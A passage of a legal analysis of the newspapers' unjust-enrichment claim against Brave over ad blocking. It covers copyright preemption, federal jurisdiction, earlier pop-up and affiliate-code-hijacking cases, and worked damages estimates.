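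Judge Davila accepted much the same disclaimer from the website owners, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him. The Second Circuit relied on the facts Genius had pleaded rather than on how Genius described its claim. A judge will therefore ask what the newspapers would have to prove.

If Brave let every ad appear but stopped the advertising company from recording that anyone had seen it, the reader would see the page exactly as the newspaper designed it, but the newspaper would still lose the payment. That would not be a dispute about display or adaptation. If Brave instead blocked an unpaid notice for the newspaper's own podcast, the page would look different, but the newspaper would lose no advertising payment. The look of the page and the advertising revenue can therefore change independently, and the fifth count is about the revenue. This is good support for the newspapers' statement, but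 only if they leave the look of the page out of their argument.

### The newspapers' dilemma

The newspapers have to show that Brave gained at their expense, and their articles supply much of that connection, so the claim is harder to prove if it leaves the articles out. They could complain that Brave earns money from readers of their journalism while stripping out the ads that pay for it. That claim is easy to understand, but it looks like a demand for payment for the use and display of articles, which copyright law already governs.

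If the four newspapers take the articles out of their claim, what remains is that Brave stopped some payments from their advertisers and earned other payments from its own. Any website with ads could claim the same, even one that shows only weather forecasts. Nothing would then connect these newspapers in particular to the money a car maker paid Brave for a new-tab image. They would also find it harder to show the close relationship with Brave that New York law requires.

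The trade-off is clearest when Brave's products are considered separately. Search ads have a fairly direct link to journalism, but only through an index that Brave built by copying pages, so a claim to that revenue would conflict squarely with Stein's ruling.

Notification ads have the closest link to the newspapers' pages, especially in Brave's 2019 design, which matched ads to words on the page. To rely on that design, the newspapers would have to argue that Brave used their text, and describing its complaint as one about "use" did not help Ziff Davis. A notification over an article also looks more like Google's banners than anything else Brave sells does.

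The claim to revenue from new-tab images is the least likely to be preempted because no article is involved, but that also makes this revenue the hardest to connect with the newspapers.

### How each side could escape

The newspapers' best argument against displacement is that Brave's gain comes from the blocking, which makes Brave's own ads more valuable, rather than from the journalism. On this theory, the articles explain why readers visited the page, but the newspapers claim no right over the articles themselves.

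The newspapers could add that copyright lets an owner forbid others to copy or display an article, but gives no general right to make anyone display an advertisement. When Brave's browser does not fetch an ad, no copy of the ad is made. It is hard to see how blocking the ad "would, by itself, infringe" the copyright in the newspaper's article, as the Second Circuit requires for displacement. Brave could answer that a page without its ads is an adapted version of the page, and the hiding of empty boxes gives some support to this. Whether the change is enough to count as adaptation is open to dispute.

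Even if the argument works, the newspapers would still have to prove how much of Brave's ad revenue comes from blocking their ads in particular.

To get the count dismissed as preempted, Brave has to argue that the newspapers are asserting a right to control how their pages are displayed or adapted. Brave's business depends on changing web pages, so it won't be eager for a court to hold that copyright law governs those changes. The newspapers might respond by adding a copyright claim over the blocking itself, much as Axel Springer has done in Germany.

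Brave can reduce the risk by making two arguments in the alternative, only one of which needs to succeed. It could say that if the fifth count is about the presentation of articles, Congress has left the matter to copyright law, under which Brave has done nothing wrong. It could also say that if the count is about something else, the newspapers have not shown a close enough connection with Brave. This is probably its best way to use preemption.

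The newspapers have a better case on preemption alone than Ziff Davis had, and for new-tab ads they may well have the stronger argument. A judge who follows the Ninth Circuit would probably dismiss the count anyway. A judge who applies the Second Circuit's wording closely could allow it to proceed, but only in the form that helps the newspapers least with the rest of their claim.

If the Act preempts the count, the judge must dismiss it. Cardamone held that a court may not turn a preempted claim into a copyright claim that the plaintiff never pleaded and then decide whether the evidence supports it.

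### Whether the count could stay in federal court alone

Preemption also affects which court can hear the count. Only federal courts may decide copyright claims, and Judge Cardamone held that a state-law claim preempted by the Copyright Act counts as a federal claim for jurisdiction. A defendant can therefore move such a claim from state to federal court. Google and LyricFind did this when Genius sued them, and the federal judge then dismissed the case. Anthropic did the same when Reddit sued it, but Judge Thompson found no preemption and sent the case back to state court.

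If copyright law displaces the newspapers' fifth count, a federal court certainly has jurisdiction over it but can only dismiss it. Otherwise, the newspapers need another basis for bringing the count in federal court.

One possible reason is supplemental jurisdiction, which lets a federal court hear a state-law claim that shares a "common nucleus of operative fact" with a federal claim. The claims in the film case met that test easily because they all concerned the same sale of rights. The newspapers' copyright counts are mostly about a crawler and a search index, while the fifth count is about ad blocking, but there is some overlap. The direct infringement count includes copies allegedly delivered through Brave's browser, according to Rijo, and the circumvention count is about a setting in the same browser. That is probably enough for a judge to hear all the claims together at the start.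 But if the newspapers stress the overlap, they help Brave's preemption argument.

Under the statute, a judge may also decline to keep a supplemental claim when the state-law issue is new or complex, when the state claim dominates the case, or when the judge has dismissed all the federal claims. If the three copyright counts failed, the circumvention count might survive because it concerns getting past a paywall rather than infringement as such. The case would then still include a federal claim alongside the fifth count.

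If all four federal counts were dismissed early, the judge would probably leave the fifth, a state claim, to a state court. Judges are more willing to keep a state claim after years of discovery, when starting again would waste the work already done. Courts often decide fair use only after both sides have gathered evidence, so the newspapers might lose on fair use when the judge already knew the advertising evidence well.

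The other possible reason is diversity jurisdiction, which depends on the parties' citizenship and the amount at stake. A judge can't normally decline to hear a case that qualifies, and the Times's case probably does. The paper could pass the $75,000 threshold by plausibly claiming even a small part of several years' advertising revenue.

Diversity jurisdiction is less secure for the other three publishers, because a court has to trace the citizenship of their partners and members through each layer of ownership. Many American holding companies are incorporated in Delaware. If one of them is a partner or member anywhere in the chain, that publisher is a citizen of Delaware, as Brave is. A single citizenship shared by a plaintiff and a defendant defeats diversity. This happened in the film case, where the plaintiffs and one of the defendant companies were from New York.

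The Times could therefore pursue its advertising claim in federal court while the Daily News, the Tribune and the Sentinel start again in state court. Federal law would pause the time limit on the three papers' claim while it was pending in federal court and normally give them at least 30 days after dismissal to refile. They would still face section 301, which state judges must also apply, and the New York Court of Appeals' decisions on how close the parties must be.

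## Earlier cases about software that diverts advertising money

No American court appears to have decided whether a company that blocks a publisher's ads owes the publisher any of the revenue from its own ads. But courts have heard other disputes about software that ran on people's computers and earned money from somebody else's website. In the early 2000s, newspapers and retailers sued companies whose programs displayed pop-up ads over their sites. Since late 2024, bloggers and video makers have sued the owners of shopping extensions for allegedly taking their commissions. The results vary, and seem to depend mostly on whether the plaintiffs could identify a payment that the software redirected.

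### Gator's ads over newspaper pages

In June 2002, the publishers of The Washington Post, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and other newspapers sued the Gator Corporation in federal court in Virginia. Gator gave away a program that remembered passwords and filled in online forms. The program also opened pop-up ads on top of the sites its users visited. Advertisers paid Gator for these ads, and the publishers received nothing.

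The publishers argued mainly that Gator had infringed their trademarks and copyrights. In July 2002, Judge Claude Hilton ordered Gator to stop showing ads over the publishers' sites while the case continued. The two sides settled in February 2003 on undisclosed terms, before any court had decided whether the publishers could claim a share of Gator's revenue.

The Times was also a plaintiff in the Gator case, where it objected to much the same thing, a company making money by advertising to people who were reading its articles. Brave's notification ads can also pop up over a newspaper's page. But Gator's program covered the publishers' ads without stopping them from loading, so the publishers could presumably still charge for them. The newspapers' loss is clearer in the Brave case because Brave's browser never loads their ads, but their claim to Brave's gain is less obvious because most of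 Brave's ads appear elsewhere.

### WhenU and the contact lens retailer

WhenU ran a business like Gator's, and the lawsuits against it led to fuller rulings. Its free program, SaveNow, usually came bundled with other software. The program compared what people typed and read online with a hidden directory of about 32,000 web addresses and address fragments, 29,000 search terms and 1,200 keyword formulas. When it found a match, it picked an ad at random from the matching product category. Someone who visited the website of the contact lens seller 1-800 Contacts might see a pop-up ad for a competitor, Vision Direct, a few seconds later.

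1-800 Contacts sued WhenU and Vision Direct in Manhattan. Judge Deborah Batts granted a preliminary injunction on the trademark claims, partly because the pop-ups let Vision Direct profit from the goodwill that had brought people to 1-800 Contacts' site. Chief Judge John Walker of the Second Circuit reversed that decision in *1-800 Contacts, Inc. v. Whenu.com, Inc. and Vision Direct, Inc* (2005) and ordered Batts to dismiss the trademark infringement claims.

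Trademark infringement requires the defendant to "use" the plaintiff's trademark, and Walker held that WhenU had not. Nobody outside the company could see the retailer's web address in WhenU's directory, and the pop-ups appeared in separate windows under WhenU's own name. Walker compared the ads to a drugstore putting its own brand on the shelf beside a famous one. He also agreed with two federal judges, in Virginia and Michigan, who had found no trademark use when U-Haul and Wells Fargo brought similar claims against WhenU in 2003.

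Brave could quote several of Walker's remarks. Walker objected to the retailer's repeated description of the pop-ups as "unauthorized" because he saw no legal basis for requiring a website owner's permission for what else appears on a person's screen. He thought people who installed SaveNow had authorized its ads, even if they didn't realize it. Brave can argue this more confidently about its notification ads, because users have to opt in to them.

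Another part of Walker's reasoning favours the newspapers. He stressed that WhenU did not "alter or affect" the retailer's website, which he could not have said if SaveNow had also hidden the retailer's special offers while it advertised Vision Direct. Brave, by contrast, removes most of the ads from a newspaper's page.

The decision does not settle whether WhenU was unjustly enriched. Walker held only that profiting from a competitor's goodwill doesn't violate the federal trademark statute without an improper use of the trademark. In discussing the limits of trademark law, he cited an article that criticized bringing ideas of unjust enrichment into it. He sent the retailer's other claims, which included copyright infringement, unfair competition and interference with prospective sales, back to Batts and expressed "no view" on them. His list of those claims does not include unjust enrichment.

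Batts had already refused an injunction on the copyright claims. Her refusal helps the newspapers somewhat on preemption, because it suggests that showing an ad over a page may not infringe the page's copyright. But the ruling was only preliminary, and it is in some tension with the Ninth Circuit's later decision about Google's banners.

In August 2008, the legal blog Internet Cases reported on a Utah case, outside trademark law, in which pop-up ads did not amount to unfair competition. The case helps Brave only a little, because unjust enrichment in New York does not require the deceptive or otherwise improper method that unfair competition usually does.

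Brave's notification ads closely resemble WhenU's pop-ups. Both can appear in the bottom right corner of the screen, and Brave's 2019 design, like WhenU's software, chose ads by matching keywords. The plaintiffs' losses are less alike. WhenU blocked nothing, and 1-800 Contacts lost at most some potential lens sales. Before suing WhenU, 1-800 Contacts had also paid for the same kind of advertising, arranging for Gator to show the retailer's ads to people who visited particular websites, including Vision Direct's.

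### How a shopping extension can take a commission

The recent cases concern affiliate marketing, in which shops pay commissions to people who send them customers. If a YouTube reviewer recommends a laptop, the link below the video often contains an affiliate code that identifies the reviewer. Clicking the link stores that code in a cookie, a small file in the viewer's browser. If the viewer buys the laptop, the shop reads the code at checkout and pays the reviewer a commission of up to 40% of the price. Most shops give the whole commission to whoever supplied the last affiliate link before the purchase.

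A shopping extension is an add-on for a browser that looks for discount codes. Its owner also has contracts with shops and earns commissions on sales. According to the creators who have sued, the extension takes their commissions like this:

1. A viewer follows a creator's link to a shop, and the browser stores the creator's code.
2. At checkout, the extension opens a pop-up that offers to find coupons or rewards.
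3. When the viewer clicks on the pop-up, the extension loads a hidden tab for a few seconds.
4. The hidden tab replaces the creator's code with the extension's own.
5. The viewer pays, and the shop sends the commission to the extension's owner.

Like Brave, the extension runs on the customer's device and interferes with a system that pays someone else. But an extension that swaps the codes collects the commission the creator would have received. When Brave blocks a newspaper's ad, the advertiser doesn't pay Brave for it.

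### The RetailMeNot ruling in Manhattan

Half a dozen creators sued the coupon company RetailMeNot and the publisher Ziff Davis in the same court where the newspapers have sued Brave. Internet Cases' *SDNY lets tortious interference claim proceed in browser extension case* (2026) reported that on 25 March 2026, Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed every claim except one for intentional interference with contracts. Ziff Davis's own unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI had failed three months before this ruling.

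The unjust enrichment claim was one of eight that failed. Rochon reasoned that RetailMeNot had received its money from the merchants who sponsored the coupons, not directly from the creators, according to Coupons in the News' *Judge Guts Influencers' Case Against Coupon Code Site* (2026). If another Manhattan judge applies that reasoning to Brave, the newspapers will probably lose, because Brave's money comes from advertisers. Unlike the creators, who could say that the merchants owed them the commissions, the newspapers can't say that Brave's advertisers owed them anything.

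The ruling doesn't bind the judges in the newspapers' cases, and it may rest on a different state's law. Bloomberg Law's *Court Narrows Browser Extension Lawsuit by Content Creators* (2026) noted that the creators relied on the laws of California, New York and Florida. Rochon's reasoning fits Florida's requirement of a direct benefit better than it fits New York's test. If she was applying New York law, the newspapers can argue that she read it too narrowly, citing *Simonds*, where the money also came from a third party.

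The interference claim survived because the creators had contracts with the merchants. They alleged that RetailMeNot "specifically designed" its extension to replace their codes, knowing that merchants would then pay the commissions to RetailMeNot. The creators will still have to prove that the merchants broke those contracts. RetailMeNot can also argue that some shoppers would not have bought anything without its coupons, or had used several extensions before paying.

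This helps the newspapers little, because they haven't pleaded interference over the ads and would struggle to point to a broken contract. Rochon also dismissed the claim of conversion, which means taking or controlling someone else's property. She reasoned that RetailMeNot overrode the creators' codes without taking them away or preventing their future use. The newspapers would have at least as much trouble claiming that ads that never loaded were their property.

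### Capital One and the "close issue"

Nine months earlier, Judge Anthony Trenga of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia had reached the opposite result on unjust enrichment. Creators accused the bank Capital One of using its Capital One Shopping extension to replace their affiliate codes. Trenga let the unjust enrichment claim proceed on 2 June 2025 in his *Memorandum Opinion & Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*.

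Virginia's test looks harder for plaintiffs than New York's. The plaintiff must have conferred a benefit on the defendant, who must have known about it and should reasonably have expected to pay for it. Capital One argued, as RetailMeNot later did, that the money came from merchants. Trenga called this "a close issue". He accepted the creators' theory for the time being because they had brought shoppers to the merchants' websites, and Capital One had allegedly diverted a benefit it could not otherwise have obtained.

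The creators supported this theory with contracts and tests. Their agreements with AliExpress and Walmart set out when they earned a commission. Their expert bought products through two plaintiffs' links, with and without the extension, and those plaintiffs received commissions only on the purchases made without it. The creators also alleged that each generated at least 500 sales a year. They calculated that even if the extension replaced only one code in ten, there was a 96% chance that each creator had lost at least one commission.

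Trenga dismissed the conversion claim because the creators had not plausibly alleged that they owned the codes. Shoppers store the codes in their browsers and can delete them. The two rulings together help the newspapers, who also have trouble identifying any property that Brave used, because they show that a judge may allow an unjust enrichment claim over diverted money even when the plaintiff has no property claim.

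The Capital One case helps the newspapers less with their claim to the money. They can argue that their articles attract readers just as the creators attracted shoppers, and that Brave takes advantage of this. But Brave can sell a new-tab image to a car maker whether or not anyone reads the Times, while Capital One could not have collected the disputed commissions if creators had not referred the shoppers.

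Trenga based his decision only on the creators' allegations and never ruled on the evidence. The Recorder (2026) reports that Capital One settled in September 2025. According to Coupons in the News, the terms were so narrow that few creators were likely to collect anything.

### Two rulings on PayPal's Honey

The lawsuit that creators brought over Honey, PayPal's shopping extension, is a good comparison because the same judge ruled both ways on the same software. Judge Beth Labson Freeman in California ruled against the creators in November 2025 and for them seven months later, after they had added detail about the payments.

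In their earlier complaint, the creators described how Honey replaced their codes but did not quote the terms of any contract with a merchant. Freeman dismissed the complaint because it did not establish that they were, in her words, "in fact entitled to those commissions" (Bloomberg Government, *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit*, 2025). Their loss might have come from the last-click system, which PayPal didn't control. She also worried that their contracts with merchants already governed the subject of their unjust enrichment claim.

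The Recorder described this as a ruling that the creators had failed to plead unjust enrichment. Freeman later explained that she had dismissed the case for lack of standing, without ruling on the merits of any claim. Standing requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury traceable to the defendant.

The creators filed a new complaint in January 2026. They quoted their agreements with Amazon, Dell and Bergdorf Goodman, and described two test purchases from Dell through a link belonging to one of the plaintiffs, Justin Tech Tips. The company received a commission only when the buyer did not use Honey. On 22 June, Freeman let every claim proceed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, 2026).

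While discussing the computer fraud claims, Freeman found a "one-to-one correspondence" between the replaced codes and the diverted commissions. PayPal had dismissed the codes as short strings of numbers and letters, and she answered that one could describe paper money in much the same way.

The creators wanted PayPal's profits as well as their own lost commissions. In her discussion of unjust enrichment, Freeman noted that California law sometimes allows this "nonrestitutionary disgorgement" when it would be unjust for the defendant to keep the money, even if the plaintiff has no loss that corresponds to the defendant's gain, or no loss at all. The newspapers would like to use this argument because the remedy would let them avoid matching each blocked ad with a payment to Brave.

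Freeman's ruling will probably help the newspapers only a little. She was applying California law, and she discussed the remedy mainly to decide whether the creators' other claims already offered them enough. She had also already accepted that the creators had plausibly alleged diverted commissions. The newspapers would be asking a New York judge to award them Brave's profits where no commissions were diverted.

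A week before Freeman's ruling, the same California court dismissed a case in which British users of Honey sought its profits. According to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026), the users could not connect that remedy with what they claimed to have lost. They complained about discounts, while the creators complained about commissions that merchants had allegedly paid to the wrong company. Plaintiffs who seek disgorgement may not have to show a matching loss, but they apparently still have to explain why the profits should go to them.

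### A redirected payment or a lost chance to earn

These disputes involve different claims and the laws of several states, so they can't establish a single rule. They do show how much easier it is to argue about a gain when the same payment would otherwise have gone to the plaintiff:

| Dispute | What the plaintiff says it lost | What the defendant received | Result on unjust enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
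| WhenU's pop-ups | Possible sales of contact lenses | Separate payments from advertisers | No ruling |
| RetailMeNot | Commissions on completed sales | The same commissions | Dismissed in March 2026 |
| Capital One | Commissions on completed sales | The same commissions | Allowed to proceed in June 2025, then settled |
| Honey, without contract terms | Commissions the creators had not shown were theirs | Commissions from merchants | Dismissed for lack of standing in November 2025 |
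| Honey, with contract terms | Commissions on completed sales | The same commissions | Allowed to proceed in June 2026 |
| Brave | Payment for ads that readers did not see | Separate payments from advertisers | Not yet decided |

The RetailMeNot ruling shows that a claim may fail even when a payment was redirected. But both unjust enrichment claims that survived involved a redirected payment, and Freeman changed her decision after the creators gave her better evidence of one. The newspapers would have a weaker basis for their claim than those plaintiffs had.

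Suppose a car maker has agreed to pay the Times whenever a reader sees its ad, and someone opens an article in Brave. The browser blocks the ad, so the car maker pays nothing. If Brave later shows that reader a bank's sponsored image on a new tab, the bank pays Brave under a separate contract. The bank would have owed the same amount if the reader had visited only Wikipedia that day. Even if the car maker had bought the sponsored image instead, it would be paying Brave for a second ad, not for the one Brave blocked.

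Often nobody can say which ad would have appeared, because the blocking prevents the auction that would have chosen it and set its price. The newspaper has lost a chance to sell ad space, which may have a fairly predictable value across millions of readers but differs from a commission on a completed sale.

The available records differ for the same reason. The investigator behind the YouTube channel MegaLag says that Honey logged the affiliate link each shopper had originally clicked, according to PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026). If PayPal kept those logs, the creators might be able to trace individual commissions. A list of every ad Brave blocked would not show which of Brave's own sales, if any, came from blocking each ad.

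The newspapers could still copy the creators' tests by opening the same article in Chrome and in Brave and checking whether an advertiser paid them for each visit. This would probably be enough for standing because it would show that the blocking costs them money, but it would not show that the money went to Brave.

Freeman's treatment of standing also helps the newspapers answer the argument that many Brave users would have blocked ads anyway. PayPal similarly argued that some sales would never have happened without Honey's coupons. Freeman thought this might reduce the damages but didn't affect whether each creator had lost at least one commission. The newspapers can likewise argue that some Brave users would otherwise have seen their ads, and leave the number for later.

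The newspapers can also object to a rule that requires a redirected payment. Under that rule, a company that secretly took a publisher's advertising fee might have to return it, while one that prevented the fee from ever arising could keep everything it earned from its own ads. That would be a strange result if both had done the same harm. But unjust enrichment is about the defendant's gain, and a company doesn't necessarily gain anything by causing harm. If Brave's blocking is wrongful because of the harm it does, a tort claim would fit better.

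Brave has also been more open than Honey allegedly was. The creators say that Honey's hidden tab deceived merchants and shoppers, and that Honey broke industry "stand-down" rules, which forbid an extension to replace a code when another affiliate has already referred the shopper. They also accuse PayPal of programming Honey to follow those rules when it detected a likely tester. Brave advertises its ad blocking, and nobody has pointed to a comparable industry rule that it promised to follow. This makes it harder to call Brave's gain unjust, even if the newspapers can link that gain to their loss.

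Even Brave's abandoned 2016 plan would not strictly have redirected a payment, because the money would still have come from a different advertiser. But Brave would have sold an ad for each one it blocked, which would have brought the newspapers' position closer to the creators'.

The Times also owns Wirecutter, a product review site that earns commissions when readers follow its links and buy something. If a browser replaced Wirecutter's affiliate codes with its own, the Times could make nearly the same claim as the creators in the affiliate cases. Reports on the complaint don't include that accusation against Brave. If Brave's privacy features only prevented a shop from reading Wirecutter's code, the Times might lose a commission, but the shop would keep the money and Brave would have nothing to give back.

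## How much money the count could recover

The newspapers want the ad revenue that Brave earned while blocking their ads. Even if they win, they will probably recover much less under New York law, because the Court of Appeals has tied recovery for unjust enrichment to what the plaintiff lost. Either amount is also hard to estimate, since most public figures on Brave's income combine advertising with its other businesses.

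### Four ways to measure the money

Suppose an advertiser pays Brave $100 for ads that members of Brave Rewards see. The $100 is revenue. Brave passes $70 to the members, spends some of the other $30 on staff and servers, and keeps the rest as profit.

The newspapers' lost income is separate from both. It is the money their own advertisers would have paid if Brave hadn't blocked the ads, and it could be more or less than Brave's profit.

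A plaintiff might also ask for avoided costs, the money a defendant saved through its wrongful conduct. If Brave could not attract users by blocking ads, for example, it might have to spend more on marketing.

### The stolen manufacturing process

The leading New York decision on these measures came in a lawsuit between two makers of plastic security seals. E.J. Brooks Company, known as TydenBrooks, accused former employees of taking its confidential manufacturing process to a rival, Cambridge Security Seals. A federal jury in Manhattan found Cambridge liable for trade secret theft, unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

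TydenBrooks asked for Cambridge's avoided costs and told the trial court that its own losses were irrelevant. Its expert estimated that Cambridge would have had to spend at least $6.1 million to $12.2 million more to develop its machines without the stolen information. The jury awarded $1.3 million on each of the three claims, or $3.9 million in all.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, was unsure whether New York law let a plaintiff recover avoided costs as damages in place of its own losses, so it asked the state's highest court. Feinman (2018), writing for a four-to-three majority in *E.J. Brooks Co. v Cambridge Sec. Seals*, answered no on all three claims. The Second Circuit's own *E.J. Brooks Co. v. Cambridge Sec. Seals* ruling then set aside the award and sent the case back to the trial court.

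The newspapers are not reported to be asking for avoided costs. A bigger problem for them is *IDT Corp. v Morgan Stanley*, a 2009 case that Feinman relied on to explain the unjust enrichment part of the answer. IDT had a contract with the telecoms company Telefónica for a 10% stake in the operations of an undersea cable. It alleged that Morgan Stanley, its former adviser, used IDT's confidential information to persuade Telefónica to break the contract, hoping to earn large banking fees by finding a replacement for IDT. The Court of Appeals held that IDT could not claim those fees through unjust enrichment "because IDT did not pay" them. As Feinman put it, IDT had no existing right to the fees, even if Morgan Stanley had injured it in other ways.

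The newspapers didn't pay Brave the ad revenue either, and they had no existing right to it. If a judge applies *IDT* literally, they cannot recover it even if they prove that Brave's blocking cost them money. IDT arguably had the better case, since it could point to a broken contract.

The newspapers' best reply is that the 2018 ruling concerned compensatory damages, whereas they want restitution. Feinman acknowledged in a footnote that courts use "unjust enrichment" for both a type of claim and a remedy that takes away wrongful gains. Judge Wilson, who later wrote the decision about the malpractice insurer, argued in dissent that the majority's answer was incomplete, because judges could still use their equitable powers to take away a wrongdoer's gains. Presenting the claim as equitable would also help the newspapers argue for the six-year time limit, but they might lose the jury they have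 asked for, since judges normally decide equitable claims themselves.

That reply probably fails under *IDT*, where the plaintiff wanted "disgorgement" of profits rather than damages. Lawyers writing on JD Supra also read the 2018 decision as preventing plaintiffs from using unjust enrichment to recover more than their own losses. Wilson became the court's chief judge in 2023, so the court might eventually reconsider, but a federal judge has to apply the law as it stands. Even Wilson thought that awarding all of a defendant's profits would sometimes go too far, and gave the example of a car maker that used a stolen valve design and had to hand over its profits on entire cars.

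### When Brave's gains could stand in for the losses

Brave's revenue could still matter as evidence of what the newspapers lost. A plaintiff has to prove its losses with reasonable certainty, not mathematical precision. Feinman explained that in unfair competition cases, a court may estimate losses from the defendant's gains if the plaintiff first shows that the two roughly correspond. A judge might well accept the same method for unjust enrichment, but the newspapers would have to show that their losses roughly correspond to Brave's gains.

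Two older cases that Feinman discussed suggest how hard this would be. In *Michel Cosmetics v Tsirkas* (1940), the defendants stole a company's lipstick formulas and sold lipstick in copies of its containers. The Court of Appeals refused to treat all their sales as sales the company had lost, partly because they sold in countries where the company did not. In *Hyde Park Products v Lerner* (1985), the defendant had wrongfully solicited a competitor's customers. The court ruled that the defendant should have been allowed to show that some of those customers had already left the competitor, or had placed bulk orders too large for the competitor to fill.

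Brave could similarly deduct revenue from users who never open these newspapers, like the lipstick buyers in other countries, and from readers who would have used another ad blocker, like the customers who had already left. That would leave only the revenue from readers who would otherwise have seen the newspapers' ads. The newspapers could estimate their lost income from those readers directly, without using Brave's revenue.

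The copyright counts are more favourable to the newspapers. Under the Copyright Act, a copyright owner seeking an infringer's profits has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue related to the infringement. The infringer must then prove its expenses and which profits came from other sources. The owner can instead choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful.

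### What Brave earns

Brave is a private company and does not publish full accounts. In its July 2026 counterclaims, News Corp cited the research firm Sacra for Brave's revenue from token and ad sales, an estimated $20 million in 2022 and $26 million in 2023. But Sacra's *Brave* profile gives $20 million as the company's total revenue for 2022 and lists 30% growth for 2023, which produces the $26 million. News Corp therefore seems to have described Brave's total revenue as revenue from tokens and ads, and the actual advertising revenue may be lower.

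The best-known figure comes from Brave's chief business officer, Brian Brown, who said the company passed $100 million in annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Information's *The Little-Known Search and Browser Startup Generating $100 Million in Annualized Revenue*. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Brave had earned a little over $8 million in a single month. Most of Brave's revenue came from search, which includes both ads in search results and sales of search data through the API.

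News Corp alleged that the rise since 2023 came from selling publishers' content to AI companies. Brown's account gives this some support, since it credited API sales with helping Brave generate cash. But Brave's search ads were also growing quickly. Brave reported that clicks on them rose 15-fold during 2024, and Digiday's *Why big advertisers are buying Brave's search ads* put the number of clicks at 2.2 million a month.

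The price per click isn't public, but PPC Land used roughly $1 when reporting Jean-Paul Schmetz's general remarks about search advertising. At that price, Brave's search ads would have brought in $2.2 million a month, or about $26 million a year. That is around a quarter of the company's revenue in early 2025, so advertising probably accounted for a substantial part of the growth.

Schmetz, who runs Brave's ad business, said that search ad revenue rose fivefold in 2025 and expected at least the same pace in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Brave's New World*. If revenue started at $2.2 million a month, search ads would have been earning about $130 million a year by the end of 2025. That seems high, since it exceeds the whole company's annualized revenue at the start of the year. The real price per click may be lower than $1, or Schmetz may have been comparing full-year totals.

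Brave's ad revenue was probably in the tens of millions of dollars a year in 2025, and it may be higher now. The fifth count would not cover all of it, because some of Brave's search ads appear in other companies' browsers, where Brave doesn't block anything.

### Why money from search data doesn't count

Bot Mutiny reported that the Daily News complaint's figure of over $100 million is for resold journalism. The basis for the figure is unclear. If the newspapers took it from Brown's statement, it also includes ads and subscriptions.

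Brave's income from search data is not advertising revenue, because no advertiser pays it. According to Sacra, an AI company pays about $5 for every 1,000 requests to Brave's index. The company's software sends a query and gets back text and links, and nobody has to open a newspaper's page in Brave's browser. Brave could earn the same money if its browser blocked no ads.

Claiming this income in the fifth count would also make the count about copying, and a court could then dismiss it under the Copyright Act. The newspapers can seek the same money through their copyright counts, and a court would not let them collect it twice.

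Brave also earns revenue from subscriptions, such as its virtual private network and video calls, and from deals with other search engines. In June 2026, according to Sacra, it launched Brave Origin, a version of the browser without the rewards and cryptocurrency features, for a one-time payment of $59.99. Some of this revenue comes from people paying for a browser that blocks ads. That portion may be more closely connected with the blocking than Brave's ad revenue is, but the newspapers are reportedly claiming only the ad revenue.

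### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, and they show only how the calculation works. Suppose that Brave earns $30 million from ads in one year, and that 0.5% of its users' browsing takes place on the four newspapers' pages. If a court divided the ad revenue in proportion to browsing, the newspapers would get:

$30,000,000 × 0.005 = $150,000

To calculate the newspapers' loss, suppose that Brave users open 20 million of their pages that year. Brave blocks three ads on each page, and advertisers would have paid $5 for every thousand ads that readers saw. The newspapers would have lost:

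20,000,000 × 3 × $5 ÷ 1,000 = $300,000

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Share of Brave's ad revenue | Newspapers' lost income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Brave earns $60 million from ads | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| The newspapers have 0.1% of browsing | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Brave users open 100 million of their pages | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Brave blocks six ads on each page | $150,000 | $600,000 |
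| Ads are worth $10 per thousand | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Half the readers would have blocked ads anyway, and the court leaves them out | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Blocking accounts for only a fifth of Brave's ad revenue | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Brave passes 70% of its ad revenue to users | $45,000 | $300,000 |

Some of these assumptions depend on each other. If 20 million pages were 0.5% of all browsing in Brave, its users would open 4 billion pages a year. Brave counted 101 million monthly users in September 2025, so each would open about 40 pages a year, which is far too few.

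Suppose instead that each user opens 1,000 pages a year, or about three a day. If the newspapers still have 0.5% of the browsing, Brave users open about 500 million of their pages, and the newspapers lose roughly $7.6 million. If they have only 20 million page views, their share of Brave's ad revenue falls to about $6,000. In both cases the newspapers' loss is about 50 times their share of that revenue, because Brave earns about 0.03 cents for each page its users open, while a newspaper loses 1.5 cents for each of its pages they open.

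The newspapers might recover more by claiming what they lost than by claiming a proportional share of what Brave earned. The 2018 decision supports measuring recovery by losses, but Brave would answer that an unjust enrichment claim cannot recover more than the defendant gained. If a court limited the newspapers to the smaller of the two amounts, they could recover less for a year of ad blocking than the $150,000 maximum for one wilfully infringed work.

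The newspapers could object to dividing the revenue by browsing, because that counts visits to Wikipedia, which has no ads for Brave to block. They could ask the court to divide it by blocked ads instead. If their pages accounted for 2% of the ads Brave blocks, they would get $600,000 of the $30 million. Under the broadest reading of the count, they could also argue for all the ad revenue Brave earned during the period. A court is unlikely to accept that, because it would give four newspapers money that depends on blocking ads across the entire web.

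The time limit would affect a claim to Brave's revenue less than a claim for the newspapers' losses. A six-year limit instead of a three-year one would add November 2020 to November 2023, but Sacra's estimates suggest that Brave's combined revenue for 2022 and 2023 was only about $46 million. The newspapers' losses depend on how many people used Brave in those years, and according to News Corp, Brave already had about 57 million monthly users in early 2023.

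### Using real figures where they exist

The figure of $5 per thousand ads matches the rate PPC Land used for publishers in the same report on Schmetz's interview. It may be low for the Times, because a large newspaper can probably charge more for ads it sells directly.

Publicly available figures also give a rough idea of the Times's page views in Brave. Brave's 122.55 million monthly users in July 2026 were about 2% of the roughly 6 billion people online. Rijo reported that the Times had 50 million to 100 million weekly users. If 2% of them read it in Brave, that would be 1 million to 2 million people a week.

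If 1 million to 2 million Brave users each opened one Times page a week, they would account for 52 million to 104 million page views a year. At three ads per page and $5 per thousand ads shown, the Times would lose about $0.8 million to $1.6 million a year. At five pages a week, it would lose about $4 million to $8 million.

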